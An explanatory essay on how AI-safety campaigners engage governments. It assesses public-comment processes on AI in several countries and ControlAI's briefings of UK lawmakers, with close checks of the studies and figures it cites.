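- In the United States, Federal Register's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked for examples of federal rules that hinder AI. Campaigners could use a request like this to defend a safety rule that companies want to remove. In January 2026 NIST asked how to secure AI agents, which suited evidence about loss of control much better.
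- In the United Kingdom, a call for evidence on an "AI Growth Lab", where companies could test AI under relaxed rules, closed in January 2026. Parliamentary committees also invite written evidence. English courts can overturn a government decision if ministers consulted people unfairly.
- In the European Union, the Commission collects comments on planned and proposed laws through its "Have your say" website. It took feedback there on its November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act.
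- At the United Nations, the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025 and scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Governments decide what comes out of it, so an outside group needs at least one country to take up its proposal.

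## What public comments on AI have changed

Governments have collected thousands of comments on AI since 2023 but have seldom shown that a comment changed a decision. The largest public record concerns the US AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, four months after its request for information closed. Anyone can compare the responses with the plan to see which requests it included.

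### Who answered the Action Plan request

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and technology policy think tank, used AI to extract recommendations from the responses into a searchable database. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counts 10,068 submissions, 9,313 of them from individuals. About 95% of those individuals wrote about AI and copyright, many about the effects on artists. IFP judged more than 90% of the individual submissions to be extremely short, negative in tone and lacking in substance.

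This left very little space for other subjects:

- 9,313 × 95% ≈ 8,850 individual submissions on copyright
- 8,850 ÷ 10,068 ≈ 88% of all submissions
- 9,313 − 8,850 ≈ 460 individual submissions on everything else

Even if all 460 of those people had written about extinction, they would have been less than 5% of the total. Davis, the programmer whose one-page response quoted the *Statement on AI Risk*, was one of them.

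IFP found 4,784 policy recommendations in the 721 submissions from organisations, or between six and seven per organisation. About one in eight (605) concerned evidence of AI's risks, while nearly twice as many (1,129) concerned infrastructure such as power lines and data centres. IFP could file a recommendation under several topics, so the topic totals overlap.

The 605 recommendations included standard risk tests for developers or outside auditors to run, incident reporting, research into how models work, and funding for a group of government experts such as the US AI Safety Institute. Some organisations wanted the government to plan in advance how it would respond to different kinds of evidence. These measures could help to prevent extinction, but they would be just as useful to someone worried about fraud or biased hiring software. If one in ten of the 605 came from concern about extinction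 (an invented share, which could be too high or too low), that would be about 60 recommendations, or 1.3% of all those in IFP's database. Some measures that campaigners want, such as better security at AI companies and controls on chip exports, also fall under other topics in the database.

The companies that build the most advanced models tended to write about infrastructure, deregulation and international engagement, and to avoid discussing evidence of risk. They know more than anyone else about how their systems behave in tests, so officials who relied on the written responses would have missed much of the most useful information.

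### What the plan adopted, added and left out

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the final plan with the 755 comments that did not come from individuals. IFP counted slightly fewer, 721, because it kept only the submissions it thought most likely to contain policy ideas.

| How the plan compares with organisations' comments | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Common requests that the plan includes | AI education and retraining, energy and data centres, cooperation between government, companies and universities |
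| Priorities that came mainly from the administration | Opposition to "woke AI", pressure on states with strict AI laws, a review of earlier consumer protection cases |
| Common requests that the plan leaves out | Copyright, a federal privacy law, safeguards for high-risk uses of AI |

Copyright was by far the most common concern in the comments, but the plan does not mention it. President Trump did discuss it in the speech announcing the plan, arguing that enforcement should not be so strict that it holds back innovation. When the White House published the comments in April, it said they ranged from chip manufacturing to workforce training and scientific research, and did not mention copyright.

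The omission was only a partial defeat for artists. A form letter that Tran and colleagues reproduce, probably written in response to this request, objects to AI companies' demand for "special carve outs in copyright law". The plan did not grant those exceptions. People who mainly wanted the government to refuse the companies may have preferred silence to a plan that granted them, although nothing in the record shows that their letters caused the omission.

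By contrast, few organisations had made "woke AI" a priority, yet Trump signed an executive order against it around the time the plan came out. The order binds federal agencies, whereas the plan is only advice. The subject that almost 9,000 people wrote about did not get into the plan. Campaigners are therefore unlikely to get what they want from a request for information just by sending the most responses.

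The plan was mixed for people worried about extinction. It contains no guardrails for dangerous uses and no risk-based system of regulation, but it supports investment in understanding how AI systems work, so that people can control them better, and in evaluating their reliability. Both resemble some of the 605 recommendations. The White House also gave many tasks to NIST, the office respondents had named most often. Many organisations wanted to keep NIST's existing guide to managing AI risks, and the plan keeps it but removes its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

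A campaigner who wanted research on controlling AI can count the plan as an endorsement. One who wanted binding limits made no progress and may be worse off, because the plan tells federal agencies to consider withholding some AI funding from states whose laws might make that funding less effective. Endorsement also does not guarantee action. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, gives the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA. The plan mentioned this screening, which could stop someone from making a dangerous virus, but a year later it was still not compulsory.

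### Why a match does not prove influence

Several organisations asked for research into how AI models work, and the plan supports it, but their comments may not have influenced the plan. Officials may have already favoured the research, heard the idea in a private meeting with a company or university, or read the same studies as the commenters.

Commenters also choose requests that they expect the government to like. In their responses to the Action Plan request, several safety groups presented their proposals as ways to keep America's lead. If a group asks only for what the government already intends to do, its requests will be met even though it had no influence. Some matches are also due to chance, because 4,784 recommendations cover so many ideas that almost any AI plan would have included some of them.

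It is just as easy to overlook a comment's influence. If one persuades officials to keep a safeguard they were about to remove, the final text will show no change.

A proposed rule gives researchers a better starting point because it records what the agency intended before most of the comments arrived. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) uses proposed rules to study rulemaking at the EPA. Fan and Yao used language models to divide 29 of them into 12,243 separate obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, and checked the models' work against human readers. They then matched comments to the obligations the comments addressed.

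The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. Comments may explain some of this difference, but most of the agency's revisions concerned obligations that no commenter had addressed. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. This result is inconclusive because the interval includes 1, which would mean no association.

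An invented example shows how the overall difference could appear even if comments did nothing. Suppose an agency proposes two rules with 100 obligations each. It wrote the first in a hurry and will revise 80% of it whatever anyone says, and it will revise 20% of the second. Commenters notice the poor drafting, so 40 obligations in the first rule attract many comments, compared with five in the second:

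- heavily discussed obligations: (40 × 80%) + (5 × 20%) = 33 revised out of 45, or 73%
- other obligations: (60 × 80%) + (95 × 20%) = 67 revised out of 155, or 43%

The gap is 30 points, although comments made no difference to either rule.

Fan and Yao also checked whether opposition produced more changes than support. The EPA revised 62.3% of obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3% of those that at least one commenter supported. Some obligations are in both groups, and the difference may be due to chance. But if officials simply followed the balance of opinion, opposition should have led to clearly more revisions than support.

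### What studies of other rules have found

Political scientists have long disagreed about whose comments matter. Early studies found little sign that businesses had more influence than others. According to Fan and Yao's summary, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found in 2006 that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. If that holds for AI, companies have an advantage over campaign groups even though anyone can comment. But the political scientist Daniel Carpenter warns that a rule that matches one group's wishes does not by itself prove that the group has captured the regulator. Businesses also lobby in person, so when a rule matches their comments, those meetings may have had more influence than the comments.

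Whether an agency cites a comment is a poor guide to whether the comment changed the rule. *Hearing, not heeding* (Love, 2026) examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, separating the binding text from the explanation that agencies publish with it. In about two-thirds of cases where agencies cited a comment, they made no responsive change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from groups with plenty of money and staff.

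Love argues that agencies do this to protect their rules in court. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, a *Yale Law Journal* article, explains that for decades courts considered an agency's replies when deciding whether its rule was arbitrary, and that about ten years ago the Supreme Court described responding to comments as a procedural duty in its own right. An agency therefore has good reason to answer a serious objection carefully even if it doesn't intend to change the rule. A campaign named in the agency's explanation should check that the binding text changed before telling donors that it succeeded.

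Love counted only comments that agencies cited, and agencies might have made some of the changes anyway, so the other third of the citations is not a success rate for comments.

Whether a comment changes a rule also depends on what it asks for. *When Will They Listen?*, published by the Mercatus Center, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests for clearer language led to changes more than half the time, and requests for a different policy much less often. Comments about a rule's legal basis received the most detailed answers but rarely changed the policy. Fan and Yao similarly found that when organisations wrote most of the comments on a heavily discussed obligation, the EPA's revisions were more often editorial than substantive, though Fan and Yao had to guess from titles whether a comment came from an organisation.

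A small clarification can be worth asking for. If a rule requires developers to report dangerous incidents involving "deployed" models, defining that word to include models used inside the company could determine whether the agency learns that a model escaped during internal testing.

Mass comment campaigns have an especially weak record of changing rules. Balla, Beck and colleagues, in *Lost in the Flood*, studied 1,049 campaigns during 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. The EPA responded to the vast majority of them but cited them less often than other comments. The final rules showed little consistency with the campaigns' requests. The relatives and carers who won a change in Medicare's plans for an Alzheimer's treatment were an exception. A large campaign might also help indirectly by drawing members of Congress into the dispute, an effect that would be hard to detect by comparing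 comments with rules.

Nearly all this research concerns proposed rules, which agencies may have to defend in court, so its findings probably overstate what a response to a request for information could achieve.

### What commenters tell agencies about AI

Tran and colleagues have made the broadest study of comments on AI itself. Of the 13,698 comments submitted to 40 dockets at ten federal agencies, they kept 2,664, or 19%. They dropped 10,452 comments for being shorter than two pages, at least 8,327 of them from individuals, and also removed duplicates and supplementary attachments. Businesses wrote 709 of the remaining comments, more than any other group. The results therefore describe people and organisations that write long comments, and are a poor guide to the views of the thousands of artists who sent a paragraph to the White House.

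Businesses mostly cited websites, and cited 83% fewer research articles than websites. With comment length held constant, universities cited research at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited laws and court cases at more than three times the rate of businesses. Civil society organisations cited every type of source more than businesses did.

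This is surprising because some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies gain control by overwhelming regulators with technical material. Tran and colleagues found little sign of it in the comments. But companies also reach officials in other ways, including lobbying and testimony to Congress, so a company that submits a thin comment may still have a lot of influence.

An official who checks a long list of references may also find that many of them repeat the opinion of the organisation that submitted it. Tran and colleagues examined self-citations by 779 commenters and found that more than half had cited their own organisation's work at least once. Thirty-eight commenters, including campaign groups and universities as well as companies, made 55% of all the self-citations.

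These figures measure the evidence that commenters supplied. Tran and colleagues could not test its effect because many of the requests had not led to regulation. The study also leaves out requests that officials abandoned. Civil society groups may therefore supply the best evidence and still not get the rules they want. Their higher citation rate is compatible with the Yackees' finding that only businesses changed the content of rules.

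### Governments that explained their response

The simplest evidence of whether comments mattered is a government's explanation of what it did with them. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) looked for such explanations in three countries. The American case is an earlier request for comments from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology. The NTIA asked about AI models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download.

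| Country | Subject | Comments | Largest group | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Models with open weights, 2024 | 326 | Individuals, 74% | A report that did not show how comments had affected it |
| Australia | Safe and responsible AI, 2023 | 510 | Individuals, 36% of published comments | A response that linked concerns to planned actions |
| Colombia | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI, 2024 | 73 | Academics, 58% | A final roadmap six days after comments closed |

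In a speech on 21 March 2024, six days before the comment period ended, the head of the NTIA said the agency had "listened to concerns" from the public, but did not describe them. In its report that July, the NTIA noted that it had asked for comments, but did not show what difference they had made.

Colombia's science ministry gave people nine days to comment on its draft roadmap but did not attach the draft to its announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and used relevant contributions to improve the roadmap. It had six days to read 73 comments, which is enough time, so this may be true. But the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes, so the ministry's account is very hard to check.

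Australia's industry department accepted comments for two months and held a virtual town hall with 345 participants, as well as a series of smaller meetings. In January 2024 it published an interim response that described what people had said and what the government would do about it. Some submissions had urged specialist oversight, and the department responded with a temporary group of experts to help design safeguards for AI and a promise to look into a permanent body. The interim response also addressed points from particular submissions, including one from the software company Salesforce and one from an anonymous individual.

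Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive, because none really changed its policies after reading the comments. That seems a little harsh on Australia. Its expert group was a real result for people who had asked for specialist advice, but a small one, since it operated only until 30 September 2024. For people who wanted binding limits on dangerous AI, the group was at best a chance to have those limits discussed. The idea for it may also have come from the meetings rather than the written comments, and the names of the meeting participants are not public.

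In California, advisers to the governor also responded to feedback. In September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic leaders for a report on how to govern the most advanced models. They released a draft on 18 March 2025 and collected feedback through a form. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June. It has a section that separates the feedback into requests for clarification, criticism of the substance and suggestions for later research, and then describes the changes made to the report. The feedback form is in an appendix.

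The published draft let commenters object to particular passages, and anyone can now compare it with the final version. The White House published no draft of the Action Plan with its request for comments, so respondents had to guess what officials were considering.

The California process also took comments both from invited reviewers and through a public form. The academics thanked two dozen named reviewers of the draft, including Yoshua Bengio, who has often warned about extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for doubting such warnings. An invited reviewer probably had a better chance of changing the text than a member of the public who used the form. The final report supports protection for whistleblowers, outside testing and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It warns that powerful AI could cause "potentially irreversible harms", but notes that experts disagree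 about how likely they are.

The report advised the governor and took no position on any particular bill. The academics' careful response to feedback shows that a government can, with little effort, explain how it handled comments. Campaigners could ask for the same from any agency that requests their views, starting with a draft and a list of changes. California passed a safety law for advanced AI later in 2025, but the academics' response is not evidence that any member of the public influenced that law.

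### Did fewer than 1% of UN submissions mention existential risk?

Some campaigners think officials neglect extinction risk partly because so few people raise it. CeSIA's head reports in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that fewer than 1% of the 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance explicitly mentioned existential risk. The term usually covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

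The original evidence came from a search for exact words, which found "cyber" in 518 submissions, or 34%, but "superintelligence" in only 15 and "takeover" in one. Such a search misses submissions that describe the danger in other words, so a reader of the essay had an AI model check every submission for concerns about loss of control or similar dangers. It found them in 108 submissions. CeSIA's head then used another model to reread 64 submissions that a tool had labelled as discussing AI that pursues its own goals. About nine of them discussed extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence.

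- 108 ÷ 1,534 = 7.0% raised loss of control or something similar
- 9 ÷ 1,534 = 0.6% described the danger in explicitly existential terms

The nine came from only 64 of the 108 submissions, so the other 44 may contain more. If explicit mentions were equally common in all 108, there would be about 15, or 1.0% of all submissions. The claim is therefore roughly right for explicit mentions, but it does not prove that 99% of submissions ignored the danger of losing control.

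The boundary between the two categories is also unclear. The reader's examples include a group that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be developed safely. Someone who knows the debate will understand why the group was included, but a strict count might leave out its submission if it never mentions extinction. Both counts depend heavily on how an AI model interprets such passages.

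CeSIA's head blames self-censorship for the low number. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for red lines on AI, prepared a joint submission to an international consultation that named no risks. The organisations feared that officials would stop reading if they saw a risk they disagreed with. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own text. This shows that some groups hide their concerns, but not how many do. Many organisations that write to the UN about schools or human rights may not expect AI to cause extinction.

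More than 200 submissions, about 13%, called for "red lines". This shared demand looks like a promising basis for cooperation, though the phrase does not specify what governments should forbid. One organisation may want to ban autonomous weapons and another the development of superintelligence.

The essay recommends sending more submissions, because one that discusses extinction would stand out. It might stand out among 1,534 documents without changing what governments agree. Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists recurring themes from the official summary, including unequal access to AI, stronger infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. Loss of control is not on the list, but the list is incomplete. The Action Plan left out copyright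 despite almost 9,000 comments, so a few dozen more submissions on extinction are unlikely to change a UN text unless a government takes up the request.

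## Briefing lawmakers and writing to one's own representative

A campaigner who briefs a lawmaker can ask for a decision during the meeting, whereas people who answer a government consultation rarely find out who read their response. ControlAI has built its UK campaign around these briefings.

### From a cold email to a bill

ControlAI began approaching UK lawmakers in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. About three of its staff do this work, in five steps:

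1. Outreach: staff email lawmakers they have never met and keep writing until they get an answer.
2. Briefing: one or two staff explain the risk and answer questions, usually for about 45 minutes.
3. Sign-up: they ask the lawmaker to sign a short statement.
4. Public statement: the lawmaker's name appears on ControlAI's website, and some supporters go on to speak or write about the risk.
5. Parliamentary action: supporters secure debates, propose amendments or introduce bills, sometimes with wording from ControlAI.

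In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI policy adviser García Martínez says that looking for lawmakers with a known interest in AI was slow, and that cold-emailing worked better than expected. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Few offices have anyone who can study AI, so a free briefing is useful to them. Around 80–85% of the lawmakers knew AI mainly from occasional use of chatbots. Repeated follow-up emails annoyed nobody, and some lawmakers were grateful for them.

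The briefers open with the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* rather than saying on their own authority that AI could cause extinction. They hand over the statement with its list of signatories, so the lawmaker sees that the heads of the AI companies signed it. Then they explain why those people are worried, in phrases a lawmaker can repeat to colleagues, such as "AI is grown, not built". They also bring polls and press cuttings to show that voters care.

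When lawmakers suggest that the warnings are hype, the briefers answer that scientists and former employees who have no need to attract investment have given the same warnings. One lawmaker said a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, because people often abandon an assumption like this when they have to defend it.

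Lawmakers are usually polite, so a friendly meeting is weak evidence of success. ControlAI looks for actions that take some effort, such as signing the statement, introducing a colleague or offering to host an event in Parliament.

### How many lawmakers signed

ControlAI's four-sentence *Campaign Statement* reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for action on extinction risk. It praises specialised AI for science and medicine, but says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks for the binding regulation that the government had promised for the most powerful AI.

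The signatories therefore don't say in their own words that AI could cause extinction, and they don't ask for a ban. For a Labour MP, signing mostly means asking a Labour government to keep its promise. Even so, people had told ControlAI at the start that no lawmaker would support wording this strong.

By mid-May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met supported the campaign, which would be roughly 24 people. ControlAI later put the rate at about one in two. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125" at the end of July, so either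 recruitment had slowed or ControlAI had not updated its figure.

The later success rate was 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign before their meeting. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, so:

- 160 × 48.5% ≈ 78 signatures that followed a meeting
- 125 − 78 = 47 signatures that came some other way

Both results are rough, because some meetings may have been with the same person or with people who could not sign. But they suggest that more than a third of the signatories signed without being briefed first, for example in reply to an email. The rise from one in three to one in two doesn't prove that the briefings improved, because a lawmaker who was briefed in April 2025 and signed that autumn counts as a success only in the later figure.

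### What supporters did in Parliament

ControlAI credits its campaign with two debates in the House of Lords, probably those on 8 and 29 January 2026. Lord Fairfax, a signatory, secured the earlier debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). One speaker urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. On 29 January, according to Westminster Brief, a peer pointed out that Britain had limited experiments on human embryos to 14 days when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days, and wanted the same foresight for AI.

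Other groups also help lawmakers with debates. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI for helping to prepare it (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, another signatory, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft it. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 co-sponsors, including two Conservatives. NC12 would have allowed ministers to take the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, if an AI-related security failure threatened a catastrophe. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. The government would have had to report every six months on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligent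 AI, but the amendment would not have stopped companies from developing it.

MPs debated NC12 on 16 June. The minister replied that the bill already allowed the government to direct regulated organisations when a compromise of their systems threatened national security (Hansard, 2026). The government could, for instance, make one isolate an AI model. This reply addresses the request for a legal power better than the request for preparation, because an order to shut down a data centre is of little use if its staff have never practised doing it.

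MPs never voted on NC12. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three proposed changes they did vote on that day. All three failed, and the one with the most support lost by 162 votes to 246.

The bill then moved to the House of Lords, where Lord Clement-Jones, who has also signed ControlAI's statement, proposed a similar emergency power, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Ministers were willing to change other parts of the bill, and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* counts 64 government amendments. On 19 October, with the bill still in the Lords, the government proposed an amendment on AI, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. The amendment is closer to NC12's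 regular reports than to its shutdown power, and the July attack on Hugging Face had given ministers their own reason to want it.

On 8 September, Sobel introduced a much stronger measure, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the bill would ban the development of superintelligence in the UK, restrict the steps that lead to it and create criminal offences. The bill would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

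It is a private member's bill, which a lawmaker introduces without the government. Such bills very rarely become law. The government rejected this one, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Sobel argued that the bill would still force the government to face the threat.

More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back the bill, fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had signed ControlAI's milder statement by May. A signature on the statement therefore doesn't necessarily mean support for a ban.

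### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has used the same method abroad with very few people. One employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. ControlAI says this work led to the parliamentary hearings where its own staff and MIRI's Malo Bourgon testified. It has since started a Canadian campaign to prohibit superintelligence.

ControlAI also has one employee in Germany. By March 2026 it had briefed more than 100 lawmakers in Canada and Germany combined, about twice as many as two months earlier. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months.

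The German and American figures count meetings, which are evidence of lawmakers' attention. The Canadian hearings are formal debate on the record, though lawmakers may have wanted some of them anyway. ControlAI has said it is working with legislators in other countries on bans like Sobel's. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill in the US Congress as unlikely to pass.

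### Was ControlAI unusually fast?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns. They concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they had found and that donors should give it more money. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. They took their data on the campaign from ControlAI, which also commented on a draft. They disclose all of this and invite criticism.

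Their comparison mixes MPs, peers, local councillors and voters. MPs are the only group that several of the campaigns have in common, and counting them alone gives a different picture:

| Campaign | What MPs did | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | Signed a parliamentary motion | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | Backed a referendum | 87 | 1 year | 87 |
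| ControlAI | Signed its statement | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | Backed the bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against net zero policies | Signed open letters | about 50 | 3 years | 17 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined the network | 130 at its peak | up to 15 years | about 9 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at the same rate as Zero Hour and much more slowly than two of the others. Its lead over Zero Hour in the original comparison comes from peers and members of the devolved legislatures. ControlAI may have been more efficient than Friends of the Earth, which had 10 to 20 people working on Parliament. But Zero Hour needed only one or two people, with the help of about 75,000 registered supporters.

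The remaining three campaigns are even harder to compare. The charity Results UK counts membership of informal parliamentary groups over 40 years. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors, or 6.8% of the total, in two months. The assessment compares this with ControlAI's 125 parliamentarians, or 8.9%. But 125 is 8.9% of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the two Houses at Westminster, and 32 of the 125 don't sit there. Without them, ControlAI's share is 93 out of 1,400, or 6.6%.

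Signing also demands more of a politician in some campaigns than in others. Adding a name to a parliamentary motion commits an MP to very little. MPs who supported an EU referendum eventually had to vote for one, and 81 Conservative MPs defied their party to do so in October 2011. ControlAI's signatories have not faced a vote like that.

ControlAI had to introduce lawmakers to an unfamiliar idea, which counts in its favour. Only one sitting legislator anywhere had signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI began, whereas 61% of the public already supported a referendum when the People's Pledge started. The comparison is therefore fair evidence that three people can recruit lawmakers quickly to a new cause, but it can't show that ControlAI was faster than anyone else.

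The campaigns' later results are more informative. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the Big Ask began, and Parliament passed it in 2008. After a similar time, ControlAI had a backbench amendment. The Big Ask had more than 100 organisations behind it and got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs.

### Ten thousand emails or three members of staff

ControlAI's supporters in the UK have sent over 10,000 emails to lawmakers. The assessment credits these emails alone with about 5 to 10 of the 125 signatories and the work of ControlAI's staff with most of the rest:

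- 10,000 emails ÷ 10 signatories = 1,000 emails each
- 10,000 emails ÷ 5 signatories = 2,000 emails each
- 3 staff × 16 months = 48 months of work
- 48 months ÷ about 118 other signatories ≈ 0.4 months each, or about nine working days

An email takes far less time than a briefing, so this comparison favours briefings less heavily than it seems to. If each email took five minutes, an invented figure, 1,000 to 2,000 emails would take 10 to 21 eight-hour days. At two minutes each, they would take four to eight days, slightly less than the staff time spent per signature. The volunteers' time also costs ControlAI almost nothing.

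Peers make up almost half of the signatories at Westminster. They have no constituents, so nobody could write to them as a voter, and only briefings or ControlAI's own emails could have recruited most of them. Most of the public's emails also came in the second half of 2025 or later, so they had less time to have an effect.

Briefings and constituent emails can help each other. An MP who receives 20 emails about superintelligence may be more willing to accept a briefing, and if the MP then signs, ControlAI will probably credit the briefing. Other MPs would have signed without any emails. ControlAI's estimate of 5 to 10 has no comparison group of MPs whose constituents didn't write.

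Briefings have the same problem, because lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation. The 48.5% rate is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if ControlAI could brief everyone. The campaign could learn more by randomly choosing half of the MPs it hasn't yet reached, asking supporters in those constituencies to email their MP, and then inviting all of the unreached MPs to a briefing. A higher acceptance rate in the chosen half would suggest that the emails helped.

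### What experiments on constituent contact found

Researchers have run experiments of this kind in American state legislatures. For *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), the political scientist Daniel Bergan randomly chose which New Hampshire legislators would receive emails from a real campaign for smoke-free workplaces. The emails had a substantial effect on how legislators voted. For *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Richard Cole studied phone calls to Michigan legislators about a bill against bullying in schools. Calls from constituents made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

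These are encouraging results for a cheap method, but the conditions were favourable. New Hampshire's House has 400 members, each representing only a few thousand people, so a handful of emails stands out. The legislators also had a particular bill to vote on. An MP in London represents many more people, usually votes with the party and has not had a vote on superintelligence. Twelve extra points of support can decide a close vote, but only if the government allows the bill to reach one.

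*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, describes an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members. The members had all donated to political campaigns, but the group chose at random whether to describe them to each office as donors or only as constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the office was told the members were donors. An ordinary American voter should therefore expect to meet a junior staff member. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any lawmaker's vote.

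Congressional staff say that personal messages influence lawmakers more than form emails do. For *Communicating with Congress* (2011), the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, asked staff what would influence a lawmaker who had not yet decided on an issue. Nearly all said that a visit from a constituent would have at least some influence. About nine in ten said the same of an individual email or letter, but only about half said so of identical form emails. Staff may not know what changes a lawmaker's mind, and telling voters that their letters matter flatters them. But the large gap between personal messages and form emails suggests that campaigns should ask supporters to write at least a few sentences of their own.

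A personal letter also lets the writer choose a reason that the lawmaker's other constituents will recognise. The message experiments suggest this will often be a more immediate harm than extinction.

### Why backbench support may not be enough

Most of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers, lawmakers with no post in government, while the AI companies spend much of their effort on ministers.

lgonza and their co-author used official disclosures to count at least 530 meetings about AI between UK ministers and companies or other supporters of AI. ControlAI had about one meeting with ministers. The science and technology department, which was then the lead department on AI, held 314 of the 530 meetings, about five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined.

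These figures cover October 2024 to December 2025, which includes most but not all of ControlAI's 16 months. The assessment gives a ratio of 8.7 industry voices to one other at the department, but 314 divided by 28 is about 11, so it must have grouped the meetings in more than one way. Ministers also have good reasons to meet companies, and many of the meetings may have been about investment or public services. The total shows how much more often ministers hear from companies, but it doesn't show that companies lobbied against limits on superintelligence 530 times.

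Similarly, several lawmakers told ControlAI that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. No official record shows how often companies meet ordinary MPs, so nobody can make the same comparison for Parliament.

The government's answers have changed less than the list of supporters. In November 2025 a minister wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the government pointed to a planned "regulation for growth Bill". Two months later it declined to support a ban.

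Written questions can also fail to get a direct answer. PoliticsHome reported that a lawmaker who asked when the government would consult on regulating the most advanced AI received a general statement of its attitude, with no date.

ControlAI says it has also briefed the prime minister's office, where it presented a draft bill. It has had a clearer target since the change of prime minister in summer 2026, because the new AI minister attends cabinet. Supporters in Parliament can help, since a minister is more likely to give time to a group of governing-party MPs than to a small campaign.

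### How one person can contact one representative

Most people can't spend months briefing politicians, but anyone with a representative can follow a shorter version of the same method.

1. Look up what the representative has already said and done about AI. Hansard, the official record of the UK Parliament, can be searched by name, and ControlAI's website lists its supporters. A representative who has already signed the statement needs a different request from one who has never mentioned AI.
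2. Choose one thing that this person can do within a few weeks. A backbench MP can sign a statement, ask a written question or support an amendment. A member of Congress can co-sponsor a named bill. A minister can't usually sign campaign statements, but can raise a question with colleagues.
3. Write fewer than 200 words, and include a full address or postcode, because offices give priority to their own constituents. Say who you are, give one reason for concern and make the request.
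4. If nobody answers within about two weeks, write again politely. Silence usually means that the office is busy.
5. Ask for a short meeting. British MPs hold regular sessions for constituents, called surgeries, and American members have offices in their home state or district. Accept a meeting with staff, who often ask more questions and will say what they didn't understand.
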